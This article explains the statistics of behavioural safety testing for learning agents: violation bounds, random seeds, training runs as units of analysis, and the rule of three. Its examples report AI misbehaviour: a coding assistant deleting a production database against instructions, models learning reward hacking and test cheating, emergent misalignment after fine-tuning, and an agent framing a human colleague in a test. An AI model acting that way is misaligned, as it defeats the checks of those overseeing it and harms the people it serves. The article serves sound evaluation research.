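# Statistical reliability of behavioural safety tests for learning agents

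## What a claim of safe behaviour states

In a behavioural safety test, engineers put a trained agent in chosen situations and count how often it does something unsafe. They run such tests on robots, simulated vehicles and software agents built around language models, because they can rarely tell from a neural network's weights how it will act. After the test, someone has to decide which claims about the agent's safety the count supports.

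Suppose an agent completes 100 test episodes without a violation, and its developer calls it safe. The developer might mean this one agent or every agent trained in the same way. The claim also leaves out which situations the episodes came from, who decided that no violation had occurred, and how often violations might still happen. An agent that breaks the rules in 2% of episodes would still complete 100 independent episodes without a violation about 13% of the time, so the test record is consistent with a violation rate of 2% as well as zero. Whether 2% is tolerable depends on how serious a violation is, for example whether it scrapes a wheel or empties a bank account.

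The worry about such counts comes from deep reinforcement learning, the training of neural networks by trial and error towards a numerical reward. Around 2018, researchers in that field realised that published comparisons between algorithms often failed to hold when someone repeated the training with new seeds, the numbers that start a random number generator. In *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017) trained one algorithm ten times, changing only the seed, and split the results into two groups of five. The groups looked like results from two different algorithms. *How Many Random Seeds?* (2018) reports that every deep reinforcement learning paper Henderson's team had reviewed used five seeds or fewer. Safety tests have the same problem, and their errors do more harm. A wrong ranking of two game-playing programs wastes research time, but a coding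 assistant cited in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) deleted a production database against explicit instructions, after its developers had judged it capable.

### The terms, on two agents

The navigation agent performs Point Goal, a task from *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), which is a benchmark (a standard set of test tasks) for safe reinforcement learning. It steers a simulated body through an arena of scattered hazards towards goal regions. At every time step the agent reads distance sensors and a compass and picks a movement. Its policy, the rule that turns these observations into actions, is a neural network. The quickest route often leads through a hazard. In one episode, an agent trained for reward alone cut across hazards and reached 33 goals, while an agent trained under a safety constraint went around most of the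 hazards and still reached 31.

The account agent is a language model that handles customer accounts. *Rollout-Time Intervention* (2026) describes a benchmark, τ²-bench, in which such an agent talks with a simulated customer, uses software tools to look up accounts and manage orders, and has at most 30 turns to resolve the request. *PersonaChatBench* (2026) gives a similar agent a company rulebook and 132 cases, ten of which require it to verify the customer's identity before acting.

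A test of the account agent evaluates more than its weights. *What Does an LLM-Agent Leaderboard Rank Actually Compare?* (2026) treats the base model, the program around it, the tools, the prompt, the stopping rule and the resource budget as one unit. An agent is fixed when none of these changes any longer. If the developer rewords the prompt, the result is a new agent, and the old test results may not apply to it.

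A training run is one complete training of an agent. Chance affects it through the initial weights and the actions the agent happens to try. The seed controls most of this randomness, but Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues (2021) point out in *Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* that some computations on graphics processors vary even under a fixed seed. Testing also uses seeds. In *Memory or a Clock?* (2026), one seed fixes each test map and another fixes the random draws by which the agent chooses among actions. The experimenters froze the weights and replayed every map three times with new draws, which isolates the variation due to those draws.

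A scenario is one test situation, such as a map with its hazards and starting point, or a customer with a request, a set of records and the tools to change them. An episode is one complete attempt by a fixed agent at one scenario. Papers on language-model agents often call it a run, a trial or a sample. The same scenario can produce a clean episode one time and a violation the next. A perturbation is a deliberate change to a scenario, such as noise on the navigation agent's sensors. For language-model agents, Rabanser and colleagues use tool failures (such as timeouts), rearranged data (such as a changed date format) and reworded instructions.

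A violation is an episode in which the agent breaks a stated safety condition, and the grader is the program, model or person that decides whether it did. In the arena, the simulator can register contact with a hazard. For the account agent, the grader may be a second language model. Rabanser and colleagues used one to check each task for breaches such as the exposure of personal data. Somebody has to settle the borderline cases before the test begins, such as whether brushing the edge of a hazard counts, or whether it counts if the account agent changes an address without an identity check and the customer turns out to be genuine.

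### Four parts of a testable claim

A testable claim specifies the agent or agents, the population of situations, the maximum violation rate and the confidence. For the navigation agent, it might be "This agent, with these weights, enters a hazard in at most 1% of episodes on maps from the level-2 generator, with 95% confidence." For the account agent, it might be "This model, with its current prompt and tools, changes an account without an identity check in at most one in 1,000 conversations of the kind that reached the help desk last quarter, with 99% confidence." The target quantity, or estimand, of an evaluation is the exact number it is meant to estimate, including the agents and situations that number refers to.

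The population of situations needs the most careful definition, because the same set of episodes can be used to support claims about several populations. Milletarì and Kundu (2026), in *A Hierarchical Statistical Framework for Evaluating Agent Reliability*, give an example of an agent that succeeds 20% of the time on one task and 80% on another. If three quarters of requests are for the harder task, overall success is 35%. With an even mix, the same agent would succeed 50% of the time. Violation rates also depend on the mix of situations, so a rate has no definite meaning unless the mix is stated.

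Evaluators also have to choose whether a claim covers only the test items or the wider population they came from. NIST's *New Report*, a 2026 summary of statistical guidance from the US standards agency, separates accuracy on a fixed benchmark from accuracy across the wider population of similar questions. The interval for the population is larger because the choice of items adds its own uncertainty, and some pairs of language models may differ significantly on the benchmark but not on the population. Either target is legitimate if the evaluator states it. *PersonaChatBench*, for example, states that its scores describe its 132 cases under simulated customers who can influence the outcome, "not customer service in general".

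The maximum violation rate needs a unit, such as per episode or per hour. Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning*, train a small drone to avoid moving obstacles in ten-second episodes. If the violation rate were 0.1% per episode and episodes were independent, an hour of flight (360 episodes) would have about a 30% chance of at least one violation.

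Writing the claim down before the test also shows where effort will be useful. *Agent Evaluation Reliability* (2026) recommends that practitioners first specify what a score should mean and then look for the sources of uncertainty that could prevent the score from meaning that. More testing helps only if it addresses those sources.

### A fixed agent or a training method

The claims "this fixed agent is safe" and "this training method produces safe agents" need different data. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement Learning*, compare an agent to a single rat in a maze and a fully specified algorithm to a subspecies of rat. An experimenter who sends one rat through the maze a thousand times can learn a lot about that rat but may still know little about other rats of its subspecies.

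They also report a case where the difference matters. DQN, a widely used deep reinforcement learning algorithm, produced a small subset of agents in a simple cliff-side world that learned always to jump off the cliff immediately. Suppose one training run in twenty yields such an agent and the others never fall. Testing one agent for a thousand episodes would then produce either no violations or a thousand. Either result would be strong evidence about that agent but almost none about the method, whose average violation rate is 5%.

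To support a claim about a fixed agent, the evaluator must sample scenarios from the stated population and, within each scenario, the chance events of an episode, such as sensor noise, the agent's random choices and a simulated customer's replies. Chance events alone can cause large differences in results. In *From 12 to 200 Demonstrations*, Cowling (2026) tested policies on a real robot arm in blocks of ten episodes. When he tested the same frozen policy twice, the two blocks differed by 2 successes on average. He measured whether the arm delivered a ball rather than whether it did harm, but a violation rate in the same range would vary at least as much between blocks of ten.

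A claim about a training method also requires new training runs, each with its own seed and test episodes. *Measuring the Reliability of Reinforcement Learning Algorithms* (Chan, Fishman and colleagues, 2019) measures variability across training runs separately from variability across episodes of a fixed policy. Extra episodes cannot replace extra training runs. *Is High Variance Unavoidable in RL?* (2021) found that, with ten runs and ten episodes per run, testing on more episodes brought only minor gains because most of the remaining variance came from the training runs.

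The claim about a method can refer either to the average violation rate over all the agents the method would produce or to the share of those agents that stay under the limit. In the cliff example, the average is 5%, and 95% of agents never jump. If a firm trains one agent and copies it onto a thousand robots, there is a one-in-twenty chance that all of them jump, and the 5% average describes that risk badly. For the share of agents, Patterson and colleagues recommend a tolerance interval, which is a range that contains a chosen proportion of agents at a chosen confidence level. With more runs, this interval approaches the true spread between agents, whereas a confidence interval for the average keeps shrinking.

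A buyer of one frozen agent needs a claim about that agent, because a good average across agents trained by the same method does not show that this one is safe. A laboratory that publishes an algorithm needs a claim about the method, as does a company that retrains every month without testing each new agent from scratch. Developers of large language models can seldom afford to repeat a full training run, so their tests mostly support claims about the one agent they have.

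### Confidence, coverage and bias

A confidence interval is a range computed from data by a method whose ranges contain the true value in a stated share of repetitions. If an evaluator repeated the whole test many times with new episodes and computed a 95% interval each time, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true violation rate. The 95% describes the method, and *On variation and uncertainty* warns against the common reading that one particular interval has a 95% chance of containing the true value. It adds that the 95% holds only if the assumptions behind the calculation are realistic.

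The upper end of the interval matters most for safety, so evaluators often compute a one-sided interval and report its upper bound, which is the highest violation rate still compatible with the data at the stated confidence. After 100 episodes without a violation, the 95% upper bound is about 3%, because an agent with a violation rate of 3% would complete 100 episodes without a violation only about 5% of the time. This assumes that the episodes were independent and came from the population the claim covers.

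Coverage is the share of repetitions in which a procedure's interval contains the true value, and it can fall below the stated confidence level. Agarwal and colleagues tested the coverage of intervals built by resampling the observed scores. They trained an algorithm 200 times, drew 10,000 small subsets of those runs, and counted how often the interval from a subset contained the value from the full set. With only three runs, the nominal 95% intervals were too narrow. A safety claim based on such an interval therefore has weaker support than the 95% figure implies.

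Random error is the part of the difference between an estimate and the true value that is due to chance in sampling. It shrinks with more data if the data are of the right kind. Milletarì and Kundu show that repeating the same tasks can make the uncertainty about those tasks as small as one likes, while the uncertainty about tasks outside the test remains. Only testing on new tasks reduces this remaining uncertainty.

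Bias is error in the same direction every time, so more data do not reduce it. If a grader misses half of all violations and an agent's true violation rate is 2%, the recorded rate will be around 1%. With 100 episodes and one recorded violation, a 95% interval reaches to about 5% and includes the true rate. With 10,000 episodes, the interval runs from roughly 0.8% to 1.2% and excludes the true rate, so the larger test makes the evaluator more confident in a wrong answer. *Efficient Benchmarking of AI Agents* (2026) lists faulty graders and tasks chosen for the designers' convenience among the biases of existing agent benchmarks, and notes that running more tasks cannot eliminate either.

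### Expected cost and the probability of a violation

Many safety benchmarks do not count violations at all. They build on the constrained Markov decision process, a mathematical model of an agent that acts step by step. An ordinary Markov decision process consists of states, actions, probabilities for the next state, and a reward at each step. The constrained version adds a cost at each step and a limit d. The agent should earn as much reward as possible while its expected total cost stays within the limit:

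C(π) = E[ Σₜ γᵗ c(sₜ, aₜ) ] ≤ d

Here π is the policy, c(sₜ, aₜ) is the cost of taking action aₜ in state sₜ, and the discount factor γ gives later costs slightly less weight. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2024) says this definition is popular partly because total cost has the same structure as total reward, so existing training methods can handle it.

The limit applies to an average. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) states that its constraint does not guarantee that every trajectory stays within d. In *CRAX*, a policy counts as safe when its total cost per episode, averaged over 128 test episodes, stays below 25. If each time step inside a hazard costs one unit, an agent that spends 20 steps in a hazard in every episode averages 20 and passes, even though its violation rate, the share of episodes in which it enters a hazard, is 100%.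 An agent that avoids hazards in 95 episodes out of 100 but spends 600 steps in a hazard in each of the other five has a violation rate of only 5%, yet it averages 30 and fails.

The probability of a violation cannot exceed the expected number of unsafe steps, because every episode with a violation contains at least one unsafe step. If that number is at most 0.01, the violation rate is at most 1%. Mestres and colleagues prove a version of this for a suitably chosen cost, and stress that the converse fails. A limit of 25 on the expected number of unsafe steps implies nothing about the violation rate, which is perhaps why *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning* (2023) treats the cumulative constraint as a more lenient form of the probabilistic one.

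Training and testing can use different definitions of safe behaviour. When Mestres and colleagues tried to train directly on the probability of a violation, learning tended to stall, possibly because the signal was too sparse. They trained on a cumulative cost instead, but still reported the share of episodes with at least one violation. A claim about the violation rate requires that share, which can usually be calculated if a benchmark logs the cost of every episode.

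Counting violations ignores severity, since brief contact with a hazard and a long stay in it each count once. Rabanser and colleagues therefore score how often an agent breaks its constraints separately from how severe the breaches are. For the account agent, a leaked address and a deleted customer database would each count as one violation, but a developer who tolerates the first in one conversation out of 1,000 will want a much lower limit for the second.

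## How safety varies between training runs

Training an agent twice with the same code, data and settings but different random seeds produces two different neural networks, and one may break a safety condition much more often than the other. As in the cliff example, only repeated training reveals this difference. The number of training runs needed depends on whether the developer wants to know how safe the method's agents are on average or what proportion of them are unsafe.

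### Why another seed gives another agent

The initial weights, the actions an agent happens to try, and the situations the simulator presents all differ from run to run. Henderson and colleagues name the last of these, the randomness of the environment, as a source of variance. Small early differences can grow because the agent learns from experience that its own actions generate. In one run, the navigation agent might hit a hazard in its first few episodes and learn to keep its distance. In another, it might reach several goals by cutting through a hazard, and most of its later experience would then come from that route.

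Fine-tuning, the further training of an existing model on a smaller dataset, starts from the same model every time, but the seed still sets the order of the training examples. In LoRA, a common method that trains a small set of added weights and leaves the original ones unchanged, the seed also sets the starting values of the added weights. Reinforcement learning on a language model adds further randomness through the model's own answers.

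Training runs with the same seed can still differ, partly because of rounding. A graphics processor adds many numbers in parallel, and the total depends slightly on the order of the additions. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026) reproduces a training method meant to prevent reward hacking, which means earning reward through a flaw in how the reward is computed, without doing the intended task. The paper traces some of the variation between same-seed runs to two standard software libraries. These differences do little harm to the statistics, which require runs to be independent but not reproducible. But a developer who retrains with an old seed cannot assume that the new agent is the same as the one that passed the test.

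Chance matters most when the agent has to discover the unsafe behaviour. A coding agent can learn from reward to cheat its tests only after an attempt at cheating has been rewarded. Suppose an agent tries the exploit in one out of 1,000 attempts at a task, and training consists of 960 attempts. The exploit would never occur in about 38% of training runs, and in the others a single success might start its spread. Jose and Stastny (2026) describe an all-or-nothing pattern like this in *Shallow Beliefs*. Some runs never learned to hack, while in those that did, nearly 100% of attempts were hacks by the end.

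### Repeated runs in simulated control tasks

Henderson and colleagues ran TRPO, a standard algorithm, ten times on HalfCheetah, a simulated two-legged runner, and split the runs into two groups of five. Only the seeds differed, yet a t-test averaged over all of training gave p = 0.0016. There are 126 ways to divide ten runs into two groups of five, and some of them will show a wide gap by chance. The experiment therefore shows that averages over five runs can mislead, but it does not measure how often they do. Henderson and colleagues did not recommend a fixed number of runs, but suggested power analysis as a guide. They also criticised reporting only the best few of several runs, which in a safety evaluation would leave out the agents that matter.

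Tomilin and colleagues had a much faster simulator, so they could measure how uncertainty falls as the number of runs grows. They trained eight algorithms on the easiest level of each of the eight *CRAX* tasks, with 20 seeds and 500 million steps per run, for a total of 1,280 runs. All of the algorithms except PPO are designed to limit cost. For each number of seeds, they computed a 95% confidence interval for the mean final score and expressed its half-width as a percentage of that mean. Averaged over tasks, the half-width was about 90% with two seeds, 40% with three and 22% with five. With ten seeds, it ranged from about 5% on the easiest tasks to about 30% on the hardest.

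Standard theory predicts this kind of curve. If the scores of different runs follow a normal distribution, the half-width of the interval is

h = t · s / √n

where n is the number of runs, s is the standard deviation between them, and t is a factor that allows for having estimated s from the same few runs. The half-width is about 9 times s with two runs, 2.5 times with three, 1.2 times with five, 0.7 times with ten and 0.5 times with twenty. Most of the early improvement comes from the factor t, which is enormous when two runs have to reveal the spread of all possible runs. After five runs or so only the square root is left, and halving the interval takes about four times as many runs.

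The formula works badly when most runs succeed and a few fail completely. Tomilin and colleagues found that intervals on the hardest tasks were still about 30% with 20 seeds, because the agent occasionally failed to learn a useful policy. Small samples can also make results look more consistent than they are. On Reacher Reach, where a robot arm has to reach a target without touching hazards, and on Point Push, where the agent pushes a block to a goal, the interval was narrower with three seeds than with 20. The first three runs happened to agree, but the next 17 gave different results, so an evaluator who stopped at three would have seen no sign of a problem.

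Each of these percentages averages over reward and cost, so they don't measure safety alone. Walker Pathway, where a two-legged robot must avoid stepping on hazard zones, was among the noisiest tasks, at around 30% with ten seeds. But no algorithm, including PPO, ever exceeded the cost limit there, so the noise is weak evidence about whether the agents were safe.

On other tasks, the number of seeds could determine whether a method is judged to meet the cost limit. Suppose that a method's agents average a cost of 20 per episode, that the *CRAX* limit for this mean is 25, and that the typical percentages apply to cost alone. With three seeds, the interval would run from 12 to 28 and include the limit. With five, it would end at about 24.4, just below the limit.

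Even a narrow interval under the limit would apply only to the average agent. If nine of ten agents have a mean cost of 10 and the tenth has a mean cost of 150, the average over all ten is 24. A rule that compares this average with a limit of 25 would pass the method, although one training run in ten produced an agent whose mean cost is six times the limit.

### Repeated runs of language models

Fine-tuning a small language model takes little enough compute that researchers can repeat it. In *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency*, Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned two small open models on two ordinary instruction datasets that contained no safety-related questions, using five random seeds for each combination. After every pass through the data, they gave each model 440 unsafe requests, and an automatic grader measured the share it fulfilled, called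 the harmfulness score. In the most extreme case, a one-billion-parameter Llama model after four passes, the score was 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another, a difference of about 40 requests.

Some of that gap probably comes from the test, because both scores appear to be from tests in which the models chose their words partly at random. If the answers were independent, this randomness alone would typically spread five scores over about 0.05. The gap is nearly twice as wide, but it is the largest among about twenty combinations of model, dataset and number of passes. Fraser and colleagues repeated the tests without the random choice of words, so that any remaining spread came from the fine-tuning seed.

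Changing the seeds did not alter Fraser and colleagues' main finding that fine-tuning made the models substantially more harmful in every case. A smaller effect was less consistent. The Llama models were more harmful on average when they chose words at random, but Fraser and colleagues warn that a researcher with a single fine-tuned model might have concluded otherwise.

Seeds matter more in work on emergent misalignment, where a model fine-tuned on a narrow fault, such as writing insecure code, becomes harmful or deceptive on unrelated questions. Schreiber and Goldstein (2026), in *Overtrained, Not Misaligned*, fine-tuned 12 open models on insecure code and, for comparison, on secure code, with two seeds each. They had the models complete 240 neutral sentence openings. Misalignment was statistically significant with both seeds in two models and with only one seed, the same one each time,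 in three more. A study with one seed would therefore have found either two or five susceptible models out of 12.

The labels "significant" and "not significant" somewhat exaggerate this difference. After training on insecure code, Llama-3.1-70B scored 0.99 points worse with one seed and 2.06 points worse with the other, on a scale of ten. Only the larger change was statistically significant.

Schreiber and Goldstein recommend stopping the fine-tuning before misalignment appears, but the right time to stop also depended on the seed. For Qwen3-235B, the last saved version without significant misalignment came at step 24 with one seed and at step 12 with the other. A developer who chose step 24 based on the first run would have stopped the second 12 steps too late.

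Reinforcement learning can produce even wider gaps between runs. *(Some) Natural Emergent Misalignment from Reward Hacking in Non-Production RL* (Golechha, Black and Bloom, UK AI Security Institute, 2026) trained several models on coding tasks with exploitable tests. One of its safety tests gives the agent an opportunity to frame a human colleague. Olmo 7B, a small open model that had learned about the exploits from documents, did so in 65% of cases with one seed and 39% with the other. When the training prompts also described the exploits, the rates were 44% and 71%.

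A researcher who had used only seed 1 would have concluded that the descriptions lowered the rate by 21 points, and one who had used only seed 2 that they raised it by 32. The averages over both seeds hardly differ, at 52% without the descriptions and 57.5% with them. Golechha and colleagues also hand-picked the version of each model they tested, from right after hacking had peaked, so part of the variation may come from that choice.

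Single-seed designs remain common. *Not All Misalignment Is Alike* (November 2026) is a benchmark covering eight open models and 13 fine-tuning datasets, with one seed for each of the 104 combinations. The paper acknowledges that its uncertainty estimates include variation in the evaluation data but not the full variation between fine-tuning runs, because more seeds would have needed much more computing time. Such a benchmark can show broad patterns across many models, but a difference between two particular combinations might be due to the choice of seed.

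All these experiments start from a finished base model and repeat only the last stage of training, so they cannot show how safety would vary if a developer retrained the base model.

### The training run as the unit of analysis

Suppose a laboratory trains five agents with one method and tests each for 1,000 episodes. The agents have violation rates of 2%, 3%, 3%, 4% and 18%, so 300 of the 5,000 episodes contain a violation. An evaluator who treats the 5,000 episodes as independent gets an average violation rate of 6%, with a 95% interval from 5.3% to 6.7%. That interval is correct for the average over these five agents but far too narrow for the method's average across training runs, because a sixth agent might resemble the four safer agents or the dangerous one.

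A claim about the method needs the training run as its unit of analysis, because the independent evidence comes from repeated runs. The data then consist of five numbers, and the interval formula for a mean gives a range from below zero to about 14%. The impossible lower end is a sign that five such uneven numbers fit the normal distribution badly, but even this crude interval reflects the uncertainty about the method better than the pooled one. Testing each agent for 10,000 episodes would narrow the pooled interval to a third of its width but leave the interval over runs almost unchanged.

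Statisticians use the term clustering for this dependence between episodes of the same agent. Versions of a model saved at different points in one training run are also clustered, because they share a history. Fraser and colleagues tested 150 fine-tuned versions, but these came from 30 fine-tuning runs, five from each.

*Shallow Beliefs* shows both ways of analysing the same data. Jose and Stastny tested whether a model that has first been taught that reward hacking is acceptable can then learn to do it without becoming misaligned in other ways. They trained Llama-3.3-70B on about 56,000 synthetic documents that present reward hacking as acceptable, and then by reinforcement learning on coding problems with faulty tests. They made four reinforcement-learning runs with the documents and five without, and averaged each resulting model's scores on ten measures of misalignment. The documents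 increased misalignment. Runs with them scored between 0.37 and 0.55, and runs without them scored between 0.25 and 0.36.

The error bars in the paper's main figure come from test samples pooled across runs. In an appendix, Jose and Stastny warn that this can understate the variance between runs, and they repeat the analysis with one score per run, using an exact permutation test. If the documents made no difference, any four of the nine scores would be equally likely to belong to the runs with documents. The test computes the difference between the two group means for each of the 126 ways to choose four scores. The p-value is the share of choices whose difference is at least as large as the observed one.

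The two groups of scores did not overlap, so the observed arrangement was the most extreme of the 126 and p was 1/126, or 0.008. Comparing four runs with five cannot give a smaller p, however many episodes the evaluators add and however far apart the groups are. When Jose and Stastny left out one measure on which the documents had already raised misalignment before any reinforcement learning, p rose to 2/126, or 0.016.

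With fewer runs, the lowest possible p-value is much higher. Three runs against three allow only 20 arrangements. A two-sided test counts differences in both directions, and swapping two groups of equal size only reverses the sign of the difference, so at least two arrangements always count. The lowest possible p-value is therefore 0.10, which is above the usual threshold of 0.05. It is 0.029 for four runs against four, and 0.33 for two against two, as in the comparison of prompts for Olmo 7B.

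The permutation test covers only the stages of training that the researchers repeated. The four runs with documents seem to start from a single model trained on the documents and differ only in the reinforcement learning that followed. If so, they cannot show how much the results would vary if the training on documents were repeated. Supporting a claim about the whole procedure would require training several models on the documents separately, then running reinforcement learning on each.

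### How many runs it takes to find a bad minority

Suppose that a share q of training runs yields an unsafe agent, as one run in twenty did in the cliff example, and that each run is independent of the others. One run gives a safe agent with probability 1 − q, so all of n runs give safe agents with probability

P(no unsafe agent among n runs) = (1 − q)ⁿ

If q is 10%, the probability that every run produces a safe agent is 59% for five runs and 35% for ten. A 95% chance of seeing at least one unsafe agent requires 0.9ⁿ ≤ 0.05, which means at least 29 runs. The required number of runs grows quickly as q falls.

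| Share of runs that yield an unsafe agent | Chance that 5 runs miss them all | Chance that 10 runs miss them all | Runs for a 95% chance of seeing one |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 3% | 0.1% | 5 |
| 20% | 33% | 11% | 14 |
| 10% | 59% | 35% | 29 |
| 5% | 77% | 60% | 59 |
| 1% | 95% | 90% | 299 |

The same formula shows that a few safe runs are weak evidence that a method is safe. If a method produces unsafe agents 45% of the time, five runs will all look safe in about 5% of cases. So if five out of five agents look safe, the 95% upper confidence bound on the share of unsafe agents is about 45%. If ten out of ten look safe, the bound is still about 26%.

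This calculation is optimistic because it assumes that the test detects every unsafe agent. Suppose the test detects an unsafe agent only half the time, perhaps because the dangerous situation is rare among the scenarios. Then, when 10% of runs produce unsafe agents, finding one is as hard as it would be with a perfect test and a rate of 5%, and the evaluator needs 59 runs instead of 29.

In *HACKTRACE*, Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained a small language model on programming problems with one visible test and several hidden ones. They classified a run as hacking if the model passed the visible test much more often than the full set. Without a penalty for signs of cheating, the model learned to hack in seven of ten runs. With the penalty, it learned to hack in only two of ten, the sixth and the eighth, so a team that stopped after five runs would have reported that the penalty eliminated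 hacking.

The team would not have needed much bad luck to miss both hacking runs, since a random five of those ten runs would exclude them with probability 22%. Even ten runs are too few to estimate precisely the share of runs that hack. With two hacking runs out of ten, the exact 95% interval is about 3% to 56%. One of the two runs also only just crossed the threshold for hacking.

Some runs in this experiment collapsed, and the model solved almost nothing. Jiang and colleagues counted these runs separately, because a model that passes no tests shows no gap between visible and hidden tests and would otherwise look honest. *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* raises the same problem about its own mostly single-seed results, in which hacking may be absent because the agents had not learned enough to hack. An evaluator who counts unsafe runs therefore also has to check that the agents in the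 remaining runs can do the task.

Other studies have found minorities of runs of a similar size. *Consistency Training Can Entrench Misalignment* (2026) examines methods that train a model to be more consistent in its answers. One variant lowered the rate of reward hacking by 27.7 percentage points on average but raised it in roughly 20% of runs, so a developer who trained only once could have made the model worse. The paper concludes that the shares of runs in which the rate rose or fell are a more robust summary than the average change.

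A small number of runs also weakens negative results. Yudelson and Ivanov (*Reward hacking without egregious misalignment*, 2026) trained two large open models on a varied set of exploitable coding tasks. Both learned to hack, but neither showed much misalignment of other kinds. Yudelson and Ivanov describe the UK institute's results as highly variable between seeds and list too few seeds among the possible reasons for their own finding. If a tenth of such training runs led to broad misalignment, there would be an 81% chance that neither of two runs showed it.

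Tomilin and colleagues used ten seeds for their main experiments because the intervals narrowed quickly up to five seeds and slowly after that. This is sensible for ranking algorithms by their average scores, since each further run takes as much compute as the last but narrows the interval less. The same reasoning does not work for finding unsafe agents. Suppose that 90% of a method's agents have a violation rate of 1% and the rest have a rate of 50%, for a true average of 5.9%. Five runs will most likely contain only good agents. The estimate will then be about 1% with a narrow interval, which gives the evaluator no reason to train more agents.

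How practical it is to do more training runs depends on the agent. In one of the *CRAX* tasks, a full training run of PPO takes about 13 minutes on a single graphics processor, so 29 runs would take just over six hours. For a large language model, 29 runs of even the final training stage may be impractical, and three or four runs give almost no evidence about how often the method goes wrong.

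## Bounds on the violation rate and the number of episodes

When an evaluator tests one fixed agent instead of a training method, every episode adds evidence about the same violation rate, p. If each episode uses a new random scenario from the stated population and no episode affects another, the number of violations k in n episodes follows a binomial distribution, like the number of heads in n tosses of a biased coin. Episodes that share a scenario usually provide less information than the calculations below imply. The evaluator uses k and n to find an upper bound on p.

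### The textbook interval near zero

Introductory statistics courses teach an interval around the observed rate p̂ = k/n:

p̂ ± z · √( p̂(1 − p̂) / n )

This is the Wald interval, with z equal to 1.96 for 95% confidence. It relies on the central limit theorem, by which the average of many independent outcomes approximately follows a normal distribution. The square root is an estimate, calculated from the observed rate, of how much that rate would vary if someone repeated the test. If the agent commits no violations, p̂ is zero, so the square root is zero and the interval runs from 0 to 0, whether the test had ten episodes or 10,000.

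Suppose the navigation agent enters a hazard in 1% of episodes and the evaluator runs 100 episodes. There is a 37% chance that no violation occurs, in which case the interval misses the true rate, so the nominal 95% interval has an actual coverage of only about 63%. With 500 episodes the expected number of violations is five, which satisfies a common rule of thumb for using the formula, but coverage is still only about 87%. Nearly all the intervals that miss the true rate fall below it, making the agent look safer than it is. Brown, Cai and DasGupta (2001), in *Interval Estimation for a Binomial Proportion*, found that this erratic coverage is far more persistent than statisticians had appreciated, and concluded that the textbook rules for when the interval is safe "cannot be trusted".

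Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova (2025), in *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals*, measured the problem by simulating tests of language models with known success rates. With 100 questions, the nominal 95% intervals contained the true rate 92.5% of the time. The shortfall is smaller than in the example above because they drew the true rates evenly between 0 and 1, so few were close to either end. A safe agent's violation rate should be close to 0.

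### The bootstrap

The bootstrap uses simulation instead of a formula to calculate a confidence interval. A computer draws n episodes at random with replacement from the n observed, so some episodes appear several times and others not at all. It calculates the statistic of interest on this new sample, repeats the procedure thousands of times, and takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. The observed episodes stand in for the population, so the variation between resamples approximates the variation between real tests. The same procedure works for medians, ratios and trimmed averages as easily as for means, which helps to explain its popularity in deep reinforcement learning.

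The observed episodes represent the population poorly when they contain no violations. If all n episodes are clean, every resample is clean too, and the interval again runs from 0 to 0, however many resamples there are. With one violation in 100 episodes, the bootstrap interval runs from 0 to 3%, while an exact calculation, explained below, gives an upper end of 5.4%. Bowyer and colleagues used 10,000 resamples per interval and still found coverage well below the stated level in small tests. On a real mathematics benchmark with 15 questions, some of their bootstrap error bars had zero width.

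### No violations in n episodes

A bound that works at zero starts from the probability of a clean test. As with safe training runs, this is (1 − p)ⁿ for n independent episodes at violation rate p, and it falls as p rises. The evaluator rules out every rate at which a clean test would have had a probability below α, where α is 0.05 for 95% confidence. The highest remaining rate is the upper bound U:

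(1 − U)ⁿ = α, so U = 1 − α^(1/n)

Taking logarithms gives ln(1 − U) = ln(α)/n. For small U, ln(1 − U) is close to −U, and −ln(0.05) is 2.996, so

U ≈ 3/n

Statisticians call this approximation the rule of three. Kaur (2026), in *What AI Red-Team Evaluations Can and Cannot Prove*, credits it to a 1983 paper by Hanley and Lippman-Hand. The approximation is conservative because 3/n is always slightly larger than the exact bound. For 20 clean episodes it gives 15%, while the exact bound is 13.9%. For 520 it gives 0.58%, while the exact bound is 0.57%. For 99% confidence, the numerator is 4.6 instead of 3.

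Solving the same equation for n gives the number of clean episodes needed to claim that the violation rate is at most p: n ≥ ln(α)/ln(1 − p).

| Maximum violation rate | Clean episodes for 95% confidence | Clean episodes for 99% confidence |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 59 | 90 |
| 1% | 299 | 459 |
| 0.1% | 2,995 | 4,603 |
| 0.01% | 29,956 | 46,050 |
| 0.001% | 299,572 | 460,515 |
| One in a million | about 3.0 million | about 4.6 million |

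Showing that the navigation agent's violation rate is at most 1% with 95% confidence takes 299 clean episodes. Showing that the account agent's rate is at most 0.1% with 99% confidence takes 4,603 clean conversations. Most of the difference comes from the stricter limit. A limit ten times stricter takes about ten times as many episodes, while raising the confidence from 95% to 99% adds about half as many again. The limits near the bottom of the table usually require too many episodes to test directly.

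Kaur applies the calculation to published collections of harmful requests. AdvBench, one of the best known, has 520. A model that gives a harmful answer to 0.1% of such requests would have a 59% chance of a clean result, meaning no harmful answers to any of the 520. If its rate were 1%, the chance would be only 0.5%. So a clean AdvBench result is good evidence against a harm rate of 1% but weak evidence against 0.1%.

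Software developers can automate this kind of test with an add-on for a standard Python testing tool, described in *ProbTest* (Christensen, Varshosaz and Pardo, 2025). The add-on calculates how many times to repeat a test of a random program, such as a trained policy, and stops at the first violation. For a 1% limit and 98% confidence, it runs the program up to 390 times. If the violation rate were 1% or more, at least 98% of such tests would find a violation. Christensen and colleagues write that the property holds with probability 98% after 390 clean runs, but the 98% is a confidence level, which describes the test and not the probability that the property holds.

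Two other misreadings are common. One is to conclude from zero observed errors that the error rate is zero. *Refuse, Decompose, Refresh* (2026) warns against this after reporting that an automated evaluator raised no false alarms on 20 components, and gives the 13.9% bound. The other is to conclude from a low bound that no errors will occur. *Two Conformal Constructions for Adaptive Within-Document AI-Text Screening* (2026) derives the same bound for software that flags machine-written text and rejects this inference. For example, an agent with a violation rate of 0.1% will commit about ten violations in 10,000 conversations.

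### One or more violations

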